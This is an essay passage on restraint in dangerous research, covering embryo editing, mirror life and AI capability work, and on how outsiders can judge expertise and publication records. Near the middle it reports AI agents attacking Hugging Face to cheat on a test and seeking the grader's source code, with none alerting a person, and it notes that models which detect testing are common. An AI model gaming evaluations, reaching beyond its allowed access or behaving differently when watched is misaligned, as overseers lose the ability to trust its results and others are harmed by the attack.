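Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In March 2015 scientists writing in *Nature* and *Science* urged colleagues not to use it to make babies, and some also wanted to halt research on embryos.

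A month later Junjiu Huang and his colleagues in Guangzhou reported that they had tried to repair a gene for an inherited blood disease in 86 human embryos. They had chosen embryos that could not have developed into babies. Huang told *Nature*'s news reporters that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper, partly for ethical reasons. *Protein & Cell*, a much less famous journal, accepted it within days.

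The two journals couldn't prevent the work, because the experiments were already finished. Refusal by every journal might even have been a mistake. Huang's team found that few of the embryos had the repair they wanted and that CRISPR had also cut DNA in the wrong places. Doctors tempted to try the technique on people needed to see these results, which were some of the best evidence available against doing so.

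In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. He had kept the pregnancies from the public, but at least two American scientists later said he had told them his plans. They said they had urged him not to go ahead, but neither alerted the public.

He Jiankui also wrote a paper about the twins and reportedly offered it to leading journals, but none published it. Outside scientists who read excerpts in 2019 found that he hadn't reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and that his data didn't support his claims of success. The journals could deny him credit, but he had already announced the births in online videos. His main punishment came from a Chinese court, which sentenced him to three years in prison.

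His case led to more calls for a formal halt. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists asked governments to ban the creation of gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. The group included two pioneers of CRISPR and Berg, who had written his letter on recombinant DNA 45 years earlier. In May 2025, three organisations representing cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year halt. Their members mostly edit cells that patients don't pass on to their children, so, like Wilmut, they were asking for restraint that would protect their own work.

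Companies were meanwhile raising money. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) reported that Preventive, in San Francisco, had about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Companies in the field suggested that editing might eventually cost as little as $5,000. A second company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* also names Bootstrap Bio and describes a meeting in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to make people smarter or stronger. The venue is a base for a community particularly interested in the dangers of AI, so a person may want one field to hold back and be happy for another to continue.

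No company has announced a pregnancy from an edited embryo. Origin's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools might repair the faulty gene, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, where Congress has since 2015 barred the drug regulator from considering such trials. Preventive reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu* quotes Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, as saying that the company wasn't rushing and would publish its results, good or bad, before considering trials on people.

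That promise is better than secrecy, and the research may show that editing is too dangerous. But the refusal now depends partly on companies whose investors hope it will end. The refusal would probably be even weaker if couples had no alternative to editing. Many couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already test embryos made by IVF and choose one without the disease, and some of the critics recommend doing that instead.

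### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Scientists fear that immune systems, which recognise molecules by their shape, would fail to detect one, and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria couldn't attack it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned of these dangers in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* that December. The 38 scientists wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism. One of them, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, warned that the consequences "could be globally disastrous" (Zimmer, 2024). Craig Venter, a pioneer of synthetic life, also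 signed (Science Media Centre Spain, *More than thirty scientists warn in Science*, 2024).

Several of the signatories had considered a mirror organism a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, so they were giving up plans of their own. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell and changed course the year before the warning, Common Dreams reported. She gave up more than Wilmut did, since he had never wanted to clone a person. But her goal was remote, because biologists can't yet build even an ordinary living cell from scratch. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

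The warning was unusually persuasive. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, another signatory, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed that making mirror life was a very bad idea. But Ireland (2026) wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it was proving harder than one might think.

Part of the difficulty is deciding where a ban should start. Mirror molecules could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who signed the warning didn't want to forbid them. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make them much easier to produce, but it would also be a long step towards a mirror cell. If a ban covered only the complete cell, people could still do nearly all the work that leads up to it, but extending the ban to earlier steps would mean giving up some of the medicines.

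The danger itself is also in doubt. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers pointed out that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might help it evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. It would also find less to eat. The only conclusive experiment would be to create the feared organism, so biologists have had to decide from theory and tests on separate molecules. People who fear superintelligence are in much the same position.

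By 2026 the discussion of mirror life had spread well beyond biologists. Scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general warned of possible catastrophe. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from making it, and specialists met in Singapore in September. KZ24 also described proposals in *The Economist* for countries to refuse funding, watch orders for unusual biochemical ingredients, and limit AI systems that could help. No treaty specifically bans mirror life, and because nobody can make it yet, the field's refusal to do so has hardly been tested.

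### Would AI researchers refuse?

Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent for people who want AI researchers to hold back. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that people had passed up many technologies that looked valuable, including human cloning. People have refrained from cloning humans for nearly thirty years without a treaty, and several who were eager to try never produced a baby. Adamala and her colleagues dropped their line of research before any government asked them to. These cases suggest that AI researchers might be able to hold back too.

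A sceptic can answer that hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby or a mirror bacterium. People held back from things they could easily do without, but they were less willing to hold back when somebody stood to gain, as with insulin in 1977 and embryo editing now. On this view, restraint would be far harder to achieve in AI.

| | Human cloning | Embryo editing | Mirror life | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
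| Demand | Small | Moderate, though embryo testing meets much of it | Almost none for a whole organism | Enormous |
| Profit | Little | Possible, and investors are paying | None in sight | Large and immediate |
| Cost of entry | A fertility clinic and many eggs | A clinic and a modest laboratory | Years of specialised work | Low for many ideas, very high for the largest models |
| Would outsiders notice a violation? | A DNA test could prove it, if the family agreed | Not unless somebody talked | Possibly only after a leak | Large data centres are visible, but ideas aren't |
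| Agreement about the harm | Nearly universal | Wide, with growing dissent | Nearly universal among specialists | Researchers are divided |

On a single $100 million training run, Ruth's method would save a company $30 million, about as much as Preventive raised from all its investors.

The sceptic's explanation fits these cases better, but it treats demand as fixed. Nobody has spent thirty years advertising cloned children, training doctors to produce them or bringing down the price, partly because respectable clinics stayed away from the start. An early refusal can stop an industry from forming, so that there are no customers or shareholders to resist later refusals. It is still early enough for that with mirror life, but not with AI, which a great many people and businesses already pay for.

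AI researchers could copy the American commission and refuse one narrow thing. The draft AI agreement tries to do this by restricting general capabilities while allowing work such as medical diagnosis. But while scientists can clone a sheep without cloning a child, a better way to train language models, such as Ruth's method, serves both harmless and dangerous uses, as the mirror ribosome does.

Refusals also differ in how much damage one violation does. Suppose that 20 laboratories could break a refusal and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200), and the average number of violations is two. A refusal to clone humans could survive that. Two cloned children might suffer badly, but nobody would have a new reason to make a third. Similarly, He Jiankui's experiment gave him no advantage that other doctors had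 to match. With mirror life, one violation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In AI, a company that breaks the refusal gets ahead of its rivals, who then have a reason to follow, so the refusal would need much better enforcement than the one against cloning ever had.

Ruth can still stop looking for faster training methods. Adamala's decision impressed other biologists because they knew she had been trying to build a mirror cell. If Ruth stops, nobody will notice, because nobody knows she has found anything.

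## Can someone be an expert without contributing to the work?

Suppose Ruth gives up her research and writes a newspaper article warning that AI is improving too fast for anyone to control. An engineer at a large AI company replies that she has never trained a large model and doesn't know what she is talking about. Ruth answers that nobody expects critics of human cloning to have cloned a human. That's a good answer, but it doesn't prove that she knows what she is talking about.

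### Builders and outsiders

The engineer can point out that much of what builders know is never written down. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and only people with large models find out which. Builders also use new systems months before the public does, so a critic who relies on published papers sees an old and tidied-up version of the field.

Some prominent researchers have dismissed critics on roughly these grounds. In June 2023 the BBC reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. (Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet that January, seven years before he got one running, so at least one person could have made a start.)

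In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, answered Bostrom's warnings with an article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had polled Fellows of the field's main American learned society. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years, and a quarter said it would never arrive. Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

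The engineer's rule is flawed because it would leave practitioners to judge every dangerous practice themselves. The flu specialists who favoured publishing the bird flu papers in full knew the virus well, but many of them also wanted to keep studying it. The rule would also discount researchers who refuse to do dangerous work or leave it, so the more people a field frightened away, the more confident its remaining experts would seem.

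Taken literally, the rule would even protect astrology. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but thinks he is justified in dismissing their claims because their methods don't work. He adds that being right that somebody else's field is worthless is much harder than calling it worthless.

### Two kinds of expertise

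The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to understand and discuss the field as its members do without being able to do its work. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) explains that people acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time, and that reading isn't enough.

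This kind of knowledge is common. Managers of technical projects need it, and so do referees who assess papers outside their own narrow specialty. Nobody at a large AI company does all the work, so even the engineer who dismissed Ruth must know most of his colleagues' jobs mainly from talking to them.

Collins acquired his own interactional expertise among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein predicted. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise (unwanted disturbances) to about the level required, and the extra length would do the rest. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique that the large detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish conceded that the new arrangement could produce new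 noise, though he considered this a boring technical problem rather than a fundamental one.

So a sociologist who couldn't have built either machine found a gap in an argument about scaling up from the small one to the large one. AI researchers often have arguments of this kind. He drew on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, though, and he didn't think he should make the decision, because Barish would have to take responsibility for it. LIGO later reached its design sensitivity, so Barish's confidence turned out to be justified.

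Collins and Evans set a minimum standard for expertise so that strong opinions alone don't make someone an expert. Some parents became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. They cared deeply and had read a lot, but they hadn't spent time among the researchers and couldn't tell which papers specialists took seriously. That is hard to learn from the papers themselves. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a respectable-looking paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists what they thought of it, he found he was the only one who had read it, because Weber had already lost credibility with them.

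### Can a sociologist pass for a physicist?

Collins then let physicists test him. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist each answered them by email. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist, according to *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). *Nature* reported the result in July 2006. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported Collins's argument that the result showed outsiders could gain expertise in a field they had never formally studied.

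There were only nine judges, and if each had a 20% chance of spotting Collins, all nine would have failed about 13% of the time (0.8^9 ≈ 0.13). The test also banned mathematical questions, and somebody edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Collins admits that he couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. He passed after about a decade of spending more time with these physicists than with any other group, including sociologists.

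By 2015 he was going to about one meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded, so he took a harder test with eight new questions. This time markers gave each answer up to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Harry Collins | 25 | 20 |
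| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists familiar with his work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers worked alongside the specialists but scored only slightly higher than the social scientists. The sample was small, so this could be chance, but it suggests that expertise is narrow. A distinguished professor of computer science who has never worked on language models may know little more about them than a well-read outsider. The right-hand column shows a bigger problem for the public, since people new to the subject gave everyone much the same score.

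Collins also marked the answers himself, and he thought the physicists were all wrong on one question, about what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. He remembered that wind changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. But over the previous decade physicists had concluded that this effect was small and tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He could have caught up in a short conversation. He was more worried that he no longer knew the people. Of 45 physicists who emailed about a possible detection in September 2015, he roughly knew only 20, so he often couldn't tell how seriously to take them.

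Passing such a test shows that someone can give the answers that practitioners consider right. If the practitioners share a mistake, a perfect candidate will repeat it. The test could still show whether a critic who thinks the whole field is wrong understands the view she rejects, but not whether her own view is better. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. He later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

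### Epistemic trespassing

Outsiders often don't know what they are missing. Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when people who are competent in one field pass judgment in another where they are not. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical studies found that the doses didn't have the effects he claimed, Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science.

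Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. People trespass most easily on what he calls "hybridized" questions, which require evidence or skills from several fields. He considers three excuses a trespasser might offer.

One excuse for trespassing on another field is that the field has nothing relevant to add, as with astrology, but someone who doesn't know the field can rarely tell whether that's true. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, in which case she should wonder why informed people are still arguing. The most tempting excuse is that her skills carry over to the other field.

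Psychologists have found that skills sometimes transfer to new problems, but mostly to similar ones. In an experiment published in 1941, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. In a later experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure. These results suggest that a computer-security specialist has a decent chance of understanding how an AI agent escapes a test environment, while a moral philosopher who reasons well about promises has less reason to trust her instincts about it.

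Ballantyne thinks trespassers should either learn the other field or hold less confident opinions about it. He doesn't object to outsiders investigating a question, but he suggests they should perhaps "never trespass alone", meaning they should try out their answers on colleagues from the other field.

His warning applies to builders too. Whether advanced AI could escape human control depends on machine learning, computer security, economics and how governments behave. An engineer who knows how to train models is trespassing if he confidently says that nothing terrible will happen. If the engineer and Ruth both became less confident, the company would probably go on anyway, even though neither of them would have shown that it was safe to continue.

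In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the blogger Noah Smith reads Ballantyne's essay as an argument that people should stick to their own fields, and asks who defines the boundaries of expertise. His reading is a little unfair, since the essay recommends collaboration, but his question is a good one here because AI companies could choose who judges them by deciding that only people who train large models are experts on whether training them is safe.

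Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. So Ruth can disagree with the engineer, but she should be able to explain why he believes what he does.

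### Four claims in one warning

Ruth's article makes several claims at once, and being an expert on one of them doesn't make anyone an expert on the rest.

| Claim | Who is well placed to judge it | Has anyone a tested record? |
|---|---|---|
| How current systems work | People who train, test or take apart models | Yes, because others can repeat the tests |
| How fast systems will improve | Builders, and people who study trends in computing, money and methods | Partly, and many forecasts have been poor |
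| Whether people can control far more capable systems | No single field | No |
| What risk society should accept | Everyone who would bear it | It isn't a question that a track record can settle |

Builders have their biggest advantage on the first claim, but outsiders can sometimes correct them. OpenAI initially indicated that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on a test. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that OpenAI brought in, found that the agents already had a way to cheat. Most of the agents that took part in the attack were trying to get the source code of the program that would grade them, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The investigators hadn't built the agents, but they had read transcripts of what the agents wrote. They called their review brief, and OpenAI had shared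 only limited data. Outsiders may therefore have the skill that Ballantyne requires but not the evidence.

Builders have done much worse at forecasting. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists long after that. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey a year before. When asked instead when machines could do every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. A 69-year difference caused by wording suggests that they don't really know the date.

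Nobody has tried to control a system far more capable than people, so nobody has a track record on the third claim. The best evidence is how well people predicted the behaviour of weaker systems, and it is mixed. Bostrom warned in 2014 that an AI system might behave well only while people were testing it, and models that recognise tests are now common. This counts in theorists' favour, though it doesn't show that their other claims are right. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher well known for his warnings, expected agents to be more selfish and more willing to inform on each other than they were in the Hugging Face attack, where at most six agents considered alerting a person and none did.

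Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has as much relevant experience as almost anyone. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. His statement is good evidence that there is no plan, because he would probably know of one. The percentage is a guess by a well-informed person, with no earlier cases to check it against.

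Deciding what risk to accept is a political choice. Collins and Evans separate the technical phase of a dispute, where expertise should count, from the political phase, where the public's interests should. Collins once imagined a case in which gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer. Physicists who doubted a report of strong waves shouldn't change their minds about the physics because lives were at stake. But they might tell the government that the possibility, though too weak to justify more research for its own sake, was strong enough to justify caution. AI researchers could similarly consider a disaster unlikely and still report that they can't rule it out. Engineers should then have the same vote as anyone else on how much danger to accept in return for cheaper medicines or higher profits.

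### What the cloning comparison shows

Ruth's answer about cloning refutes the simplest form of the engineer's rule. Ian Wilmut and Rudolf Jaenisch knew enough to warn against cloning babies, though neither had tried it. Requiring them to clone a child first would have been absurd, because meeting that requirement would have caused the harm they were warning about.

But both men had cloned animals, and their case against the fertility doctors was based on failures they had seen, so their example can't show that a critic needs no technical experience. Other people objected to cloning because they thought it wrong to copy a person. They didn't need laboratory experience to make that objection, but they also couldn't have said how many cloned embryos would die.

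Ruth most fears superintelligence, which the engineer hasn't built either. His experience with today's models is like Wilmut's experience cloning sheep. If only people who have built a thing can judge its dangers, nobody can judge superintelligence, and the engineer has no more right to call it safe than Ruth has to call it dangerous.

Wilmut had reason to think his findings on cloning sheep applied to people, because both are mammals and he had seen similar problems in several species. But AI researchers disagree about how much they can learn about superintelligence from today's models.

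A critic could get the equivalent of Wilmut's experience in several ways. She could test finished models, as METR does, and learn what they do under pressure. This requires no new training method, but the company that built them decides how much she sees. She could also work on interpretability and study the internals of models whose weights are public. She would learn about mechanisms that behavioural tests might miss, though these models may be well behind the best private ones.

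Training small models is cheap and teaches the practical details that builders complain critics don't know. But a larger system may run in a way the small one never did, a problem Collins raised with Barish. Safety research such as RLHF gives experience in changing how a model behaves, but it can also make the model more profitable. A theorist can work out without a computer what would follow if a system had certain goals, but she can't learn from theory alone whether any actual system has them.

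Ruth has already done some of this work. Contributory expertise is the *ability* to add to a field, and she had it when she found her method, whether or not anyone else sees that method. But her experience is with small models, and she would be going beyond her expertise if she claimed to know how the largest ones behave.

### Builders who became critics

AI developers find it hardest to dismiss critics who helped build the technology. Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the way neural networks learn. He left Google in May 2023 and told The New York Times that he no longer believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, as he once had. He said he consoled himself with the normal excuse that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems,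 and later turned to safety research.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who thinks their fears about AI are badly mistaken. All three have extensive contributory expertise, yet they disagree about whether AI could escape control, so building the systems evidently doesn't settle that question. Hinton and Bengio's experience refutes the claim that people fear AI only because they don't understand it.

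Jacob Coxon had more recent experience. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, the field Ruth's method belongs to. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*). He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*). Leaving before then makes it harder to call him insincere, but it doesn't show that he is right.

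Some of what Coxon said was testimony that an outsider could hardly have given. He reported that senior researchers expressed fears in private that they softened for the press, and that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". Hubinger publicly confirmed that people at the company feared human extinction. Coxon also told Axios, as Mint reports, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew.

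He was making a forecast when he told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He would have learned from three years of working on pretraining how quickly models were improving, but not much about how governments would respond or whether somebody would find a way to control the models in time.

If the critics are right, gaining knowledge by doing this work adds to the danger. Coxon's job for three years was to make models more capable, and Hinton and Bengio spent decades on methods that the whole industry now uses. Nobody can say how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of any one of them. But small improvements add up, and if every future critic had to contribute one before being taken seriously, together they could bring those systems months closer.

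Expertise also goes out of date. Collins and Evans think that even contributory experts can lose their claim to be heard on a subject, and give the example of two scientists whose outdated views influenced South Africa's decision not to give pregnant women drugs against HIV. Hinton left Google more than a year before OpenAI announced its first model trained to reason at length. Coxon's knowledge was up to date in September, but a new pretraining method could make parts of it obsolete within months.

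Collins could fill most of the gaps in his technical knowledge with a few emails, because physicists were happy to explain their work to him. AI companies keep their best methods secret, so a former employee can't keep up as easily, and an outsider may never get the years of shop talk that made Collins an expert. The engineer's complaint therefore has some merit, but his employer is partly responsible for critics' inexperience, because it won't give them access to its models, and so is in a poor position to object to it.

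Ruth doesn't need to repeat Coxon's career. If she wants to write about how the newest models behave, she would probably learn more from six months of testing them alongside people who do it for a living than from inventing another way to train them faster.

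## Is a publication record a fair test of a critic?

Suppose Ruth spends six months testing models and then publishes her warning. A newspaper reader who knows nothing about machine learning has to decide whether to believe her or the engineer who says she is wrong, so he looks them both up. He finds that the engineer wrote a dozen well-cited papers before his employer stopped publishing its methods, and that Ruth has written none.

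### Five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether people who can't judge a subject for themselves can have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He counted someone as an expert if she has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. By this definition, Ruth could be an expert without anybody knowing it, and a famous professor might not be one. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to decide which expert to trust.

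| Kind of evidence | What the newspaper reader might look for |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether Ruth can answer the engineer's objections, and he hers |
| Agreement from other experts | How many researchers share her fear |
| Appraisals of the experts by other experts | Degrees, jobs, prizes and papers that passed peer review |
| Interests and biases | The engineer's shares in his company, or Ruth's book contract |
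| Track records | Which of their earlier predictions came true |

Publications belong mainly in the third row. Goldman points out that peer review brings in the opinions of other experts, so a published paper shows that a few referees thought it was good enough. Citations show that other researchers found it worth mentioning. The engineer's list of papers therefore summarizes what his colleagues think of him and only indirectly measures what he knows.

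A publication record also isn't a track record in Goldman's sense, because that requires answers that outsiders can eventually check. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Only an astronomer can judge the prediction today, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. Most machine-learning papers never become that easy for outsiders to check.

Colleagues' opinions are still worth having. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, studied the Italian system for approving candidates for academic posts, which assigns evaluators to committees at random. Committees whose members had better publication records chose candidates who later had more successful careers. Success was measured partly by citations, so well-published people may just be good at recognising others who will publish well. But publishing and good judgment are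 probably related.

American courts take a middle position. *Predatory Journals, Retractions, and Manipulation* recounts that in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 case about expert witnesses, the Supreme Court called publication in a peer-reviewed journal, "or lack thereof", a relevant but not decisive consideration. How much a lack of publications matters depends on why the critic hasn't published.

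### When a missing record is informative

Suppose that half of the people who publicly criticise AI development are competent. Suppose also that 70% of the competent critics have published capability work, along with 5% of the incompetent ones, who got lucky or had good co-authors. The reader learns that Ruth has published nothing. Among competent critics, 30% have no such record, and among incompetent ones 95% have none, so the chance that she is competent falls from 50% to

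0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.95) = 24%.

The reader would be right to trust her much less. But suppose most competent critics think capability research is dangerous and don't publish theirs, so that only 10% of them have published any. The chance that Ruth is competent is then 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%, so the reader learns almost nothing from her empty record.

| Competent critics who have published capability work | Chance that a critic without a record is competent | Chance that a critic with a record is competent |
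|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 93% |
| 40% | 39% | 89% |
| 10% | 49% | 67% |

Restraint also makes a good publication record weaker evidence of competence, because some competent critics won't have one, while incompetent critics who got lucky still will. This assumes that incompetent critics withhold nothing. If they withheld work in the same proportion, a good record would be as strong evidence as before.

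Someone with nothing to withhold would also say "I withheld it." If competent and incompetent critics without papers are equally likely to say it, hearing it shouldn't change the reader's mind. Even in the bottom row, Ruth's excuse doesn't make her credible, because it only returns the reader to the 50% he started with before he knew anything about her.

The bottom row also assumes that restraint is very common. For the share who publish to fall from 70% to 10%, six out of seven competent critics who would otherwise have published must hold back. If only one in ten held back, 63% would publish, and a critic without a record would have a 28% chance of being competent. MIRI's nondisclosure policy shows that some researchers withhold their work, but MIRI is a small organisation and nobody has counted the rest. So the reader can't tell which row applies, and Ruth's own reasons for holding back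 don't show how common restraint is.

The excuse matters most for people at the start of their careers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could stop doing capability research and still have their publication records. Szilard saw the same difficulty in 1939, when he asked for compensation for young physicists who withheld their first important results.

### The climate precedent

People have used publication records to rank critics before, most prominently in the dispute over climate change. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) divided 1,372 climate researchers into two groups. The "convinced" accepted that human emissions had caused much of the warming of the previous half-century. They had either contributed to the scientific volume of the 2007 report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, or signed a public statement calling for action. The "unconvinced"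 had signed statements expressing doubt.

Anderegg and colleagues used Google Scholar to count each person's climate publications and citations, and dropped everyone with fewer than 20 publications. That left 908 people, 93 of them unconvinced. Among the researchers who published most, they found that 97–98% accepted the main claims about human-caused warming. According to Scientific American's *Experto Crede*, the unconvinced made up five (2.5%) of the 200 most prolific researchers. If they had published as much as everyone else, there would have been about 20. The magazine also reported that the 50 most prolific convinced researchers averaged 408 publications, while the 50 most prolific unconvinced researchers averaged 89.

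Critics attacked nearly every step. Gavin and Eric (2010) wrote in *What do climate scientists think?*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that the rankings looked reasonable, but that Google Scholar wasn't the standard index and the counts almost certainly confused some people with similar names. They also thought a signature on a public letter was better evidence of someone's political preferences than of agreement with every scientific claim in it. Two of the three people who appeared in both groups didn't belong among the unconvinced. A documentary had selectively quoted one of them, and the other withdrew his name from a letter when he discovered it there.

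Counting IPCC contributors as convinced was an assumption too. Of the 619 contributors, 117 had also signed a statement supporting action, one had signed a sceptical statement, and 501 had signed nothing. Anderegg and colleagues replied that they got similar results when they used only people who had signed. They also cited a survey that asked scientists directly and found 97% agreement among actively publishing climate researchers.

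These errors would have to be enormous, and all in the same direction, to explain a gap of 408 to 89. The more serious objection was that journals had kept sceptics' work out. Stephen Schneider, who worked on the study and had edited a climate journal since the 1970s, answered that the sceptics had no data on how often journals rejected them. The team could also point to scientific training, which journal editors don't control. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5% of scientists who published in climate journals. If editors had suppressed equally qualified people, the two groups should have had similar training.

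The study was therefore good evidence about who did climate research. Gavin and Eric noted that it couldn't show whose policy was correct, since someone can accept the science and still oppose cutting emissions.

A publication record was a fair test of climate sceptics mainly because they had no reason to withhold their findings. A sceptic who could prove that the sun was causing the warming would want to publish the proof, because it would make her famous and, in her view, save the world a lot of money. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling later compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 leading climate scientists in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (2019), and found that the contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles. In an *Addendum*, they explained that they assumed anyone claiming great authority on climate change should have "some footprint" in the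 research literature.

Someone who thinks AI research is dangerous may have deliberately avoided publishing it. The papers also differ in relevance, since a paper on the causes of warming bears directly on what climate sceptics dispute, while a paper on training language models more cheaply doesn't address whether people could control a superintelligence. Ruth never denied that the engineer is good at his job, which is what a long list of such papers shows.

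The comparison doesn't excuse her from all publishing. If she has evidence that models deceive the people who test them, she has as much reason to publish it as the climate sceptic has to publish his proof.

### Who gets into the surveys

Polls of AI experts have a similar weakness, because pollsters usually identify experts by their publications. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey of people who had published in top AI conferences and journals. An earlier round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reached 2,778 people chosen in the same way, so Ruth could not have taken part in either survey.

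Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 300 of them think the work is dangerous. If half of those 300 stop publishing, AI Impacts could still find 850 researchers, including 150 of the worried ones. Even if all 850 answered honestly, the worried share would be 18% in the survey, compared with 30% in the whole field.

This is probably an extreme case. A worried researcher who withholds her most powerful result but publishes three minor ones is still eligible. So is someone who moves from capability research to safety research, as long as the same conferences accept her papers.

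Worry can also push the figure up. Some people enter AI research only because they are afraid of it, and they publish on safety. If 150 such people joined the 850, the share would return to 30%, and if 300 joined it would be 39%. A survey could then overstate how worried the field would have been without them, since many would otherwise have become economists or physicists. This is not a bias if the reader wants to know what people who work on AI think, because safety researchers count like anyone else. But they are poor evidence of whether studying AI makes people worried, because they were worried before they started.

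People also choose the field because they expect great things of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This optimism may not make them less afraid, since someone who expects very powerful systems has more to fear than someone who expects the technology to stall.

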